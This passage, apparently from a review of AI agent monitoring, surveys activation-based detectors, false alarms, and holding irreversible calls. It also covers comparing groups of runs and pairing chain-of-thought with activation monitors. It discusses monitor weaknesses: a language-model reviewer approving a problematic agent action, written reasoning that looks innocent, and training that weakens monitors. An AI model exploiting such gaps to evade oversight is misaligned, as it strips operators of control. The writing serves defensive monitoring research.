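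Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, had more success detecting harmful and toxic content. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn hidden states into features, grouped similar safe examples and measured how far a new example was from the nearest group. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the better of their two methods reached AUCs of 0.90–0.94, compared with 0.97–0.99 for a probe trained on unsafe examples.

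Their simpler method also failed on unfamiliar harmless text. When they added two new kinds of such text to the test, its AUC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. A value below 0.5 means that the method tended to rate harmless text as more unusual than unsafe text. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones raised the AUC to at least 0.96, but this requires labeled examples of the harm the detector was supposed to find without labels. The readings came from the last token of each response, so they don't show whether the method could detect a switch partway through.

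Agent logs have the same problem. *TrajAD* (2026) notes that a complex reasoning step can be hard to distinguish from a redundant loop. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out that the safe runs a monitor accepts may also differ from those it wrongly flags, so retraining only on accepted runs can reproduce the monitor's mistakes. An operator therefore needs to check and label some of the alarms too.

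The software can limit the disruption from false alarms by basing its response on what the agent is about to do. If an unusual hidden state comes before a command that only reads the project's history, the software can record the alarm and let the command run. If the agent is about to delete something or send a message, the software can hold the call.

Operators can also look for new strategies in completed runs and train a probe to detect them. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of agent runs and shows a person the actions that are unusually common in one group. This can find behaviour that a language-model reviewer would approve. In one case, a reviewer called a problematic action "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after receiving a report that described it. Comparing groups cannot stop the first run that uses a new strategy, but it can supply labelled examples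 for monitoring later runs.

### Reading the reasoning alongside the activations

An alarm from hidden states doesn't explain what is wrong, which makes it hard to review when the strategy is new. The agent's written reasoning may help. If the agent has just written that it will search the project's history for the change that broke the function, a reviewer can check the held command against that plan and release it quickly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading the reasoning alongside other safety methods because all of them miss some misbehaviour.

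Combining the two monitors helps more when they miss different harmful calls. Suppose each catches 60% of harmful calls and flags 1% of harmless ones, and the software holds a call if either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, together they catch 84% of harmful calls and flag about 2% of harmless ones. If they miss exactly the same harmful calls, together they still catch only 60%.

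Written reasoning is becoming less reliable for monitors as models improve, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Training a model against a monitor can also weaken that monitor, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among the possible causes of the decline. A reviewer should therefore not release a held call that the operator cannot undo just because the reasoning looks innocent. The reviewer should also check what the command would do, for example by running it in a copy of the environment.
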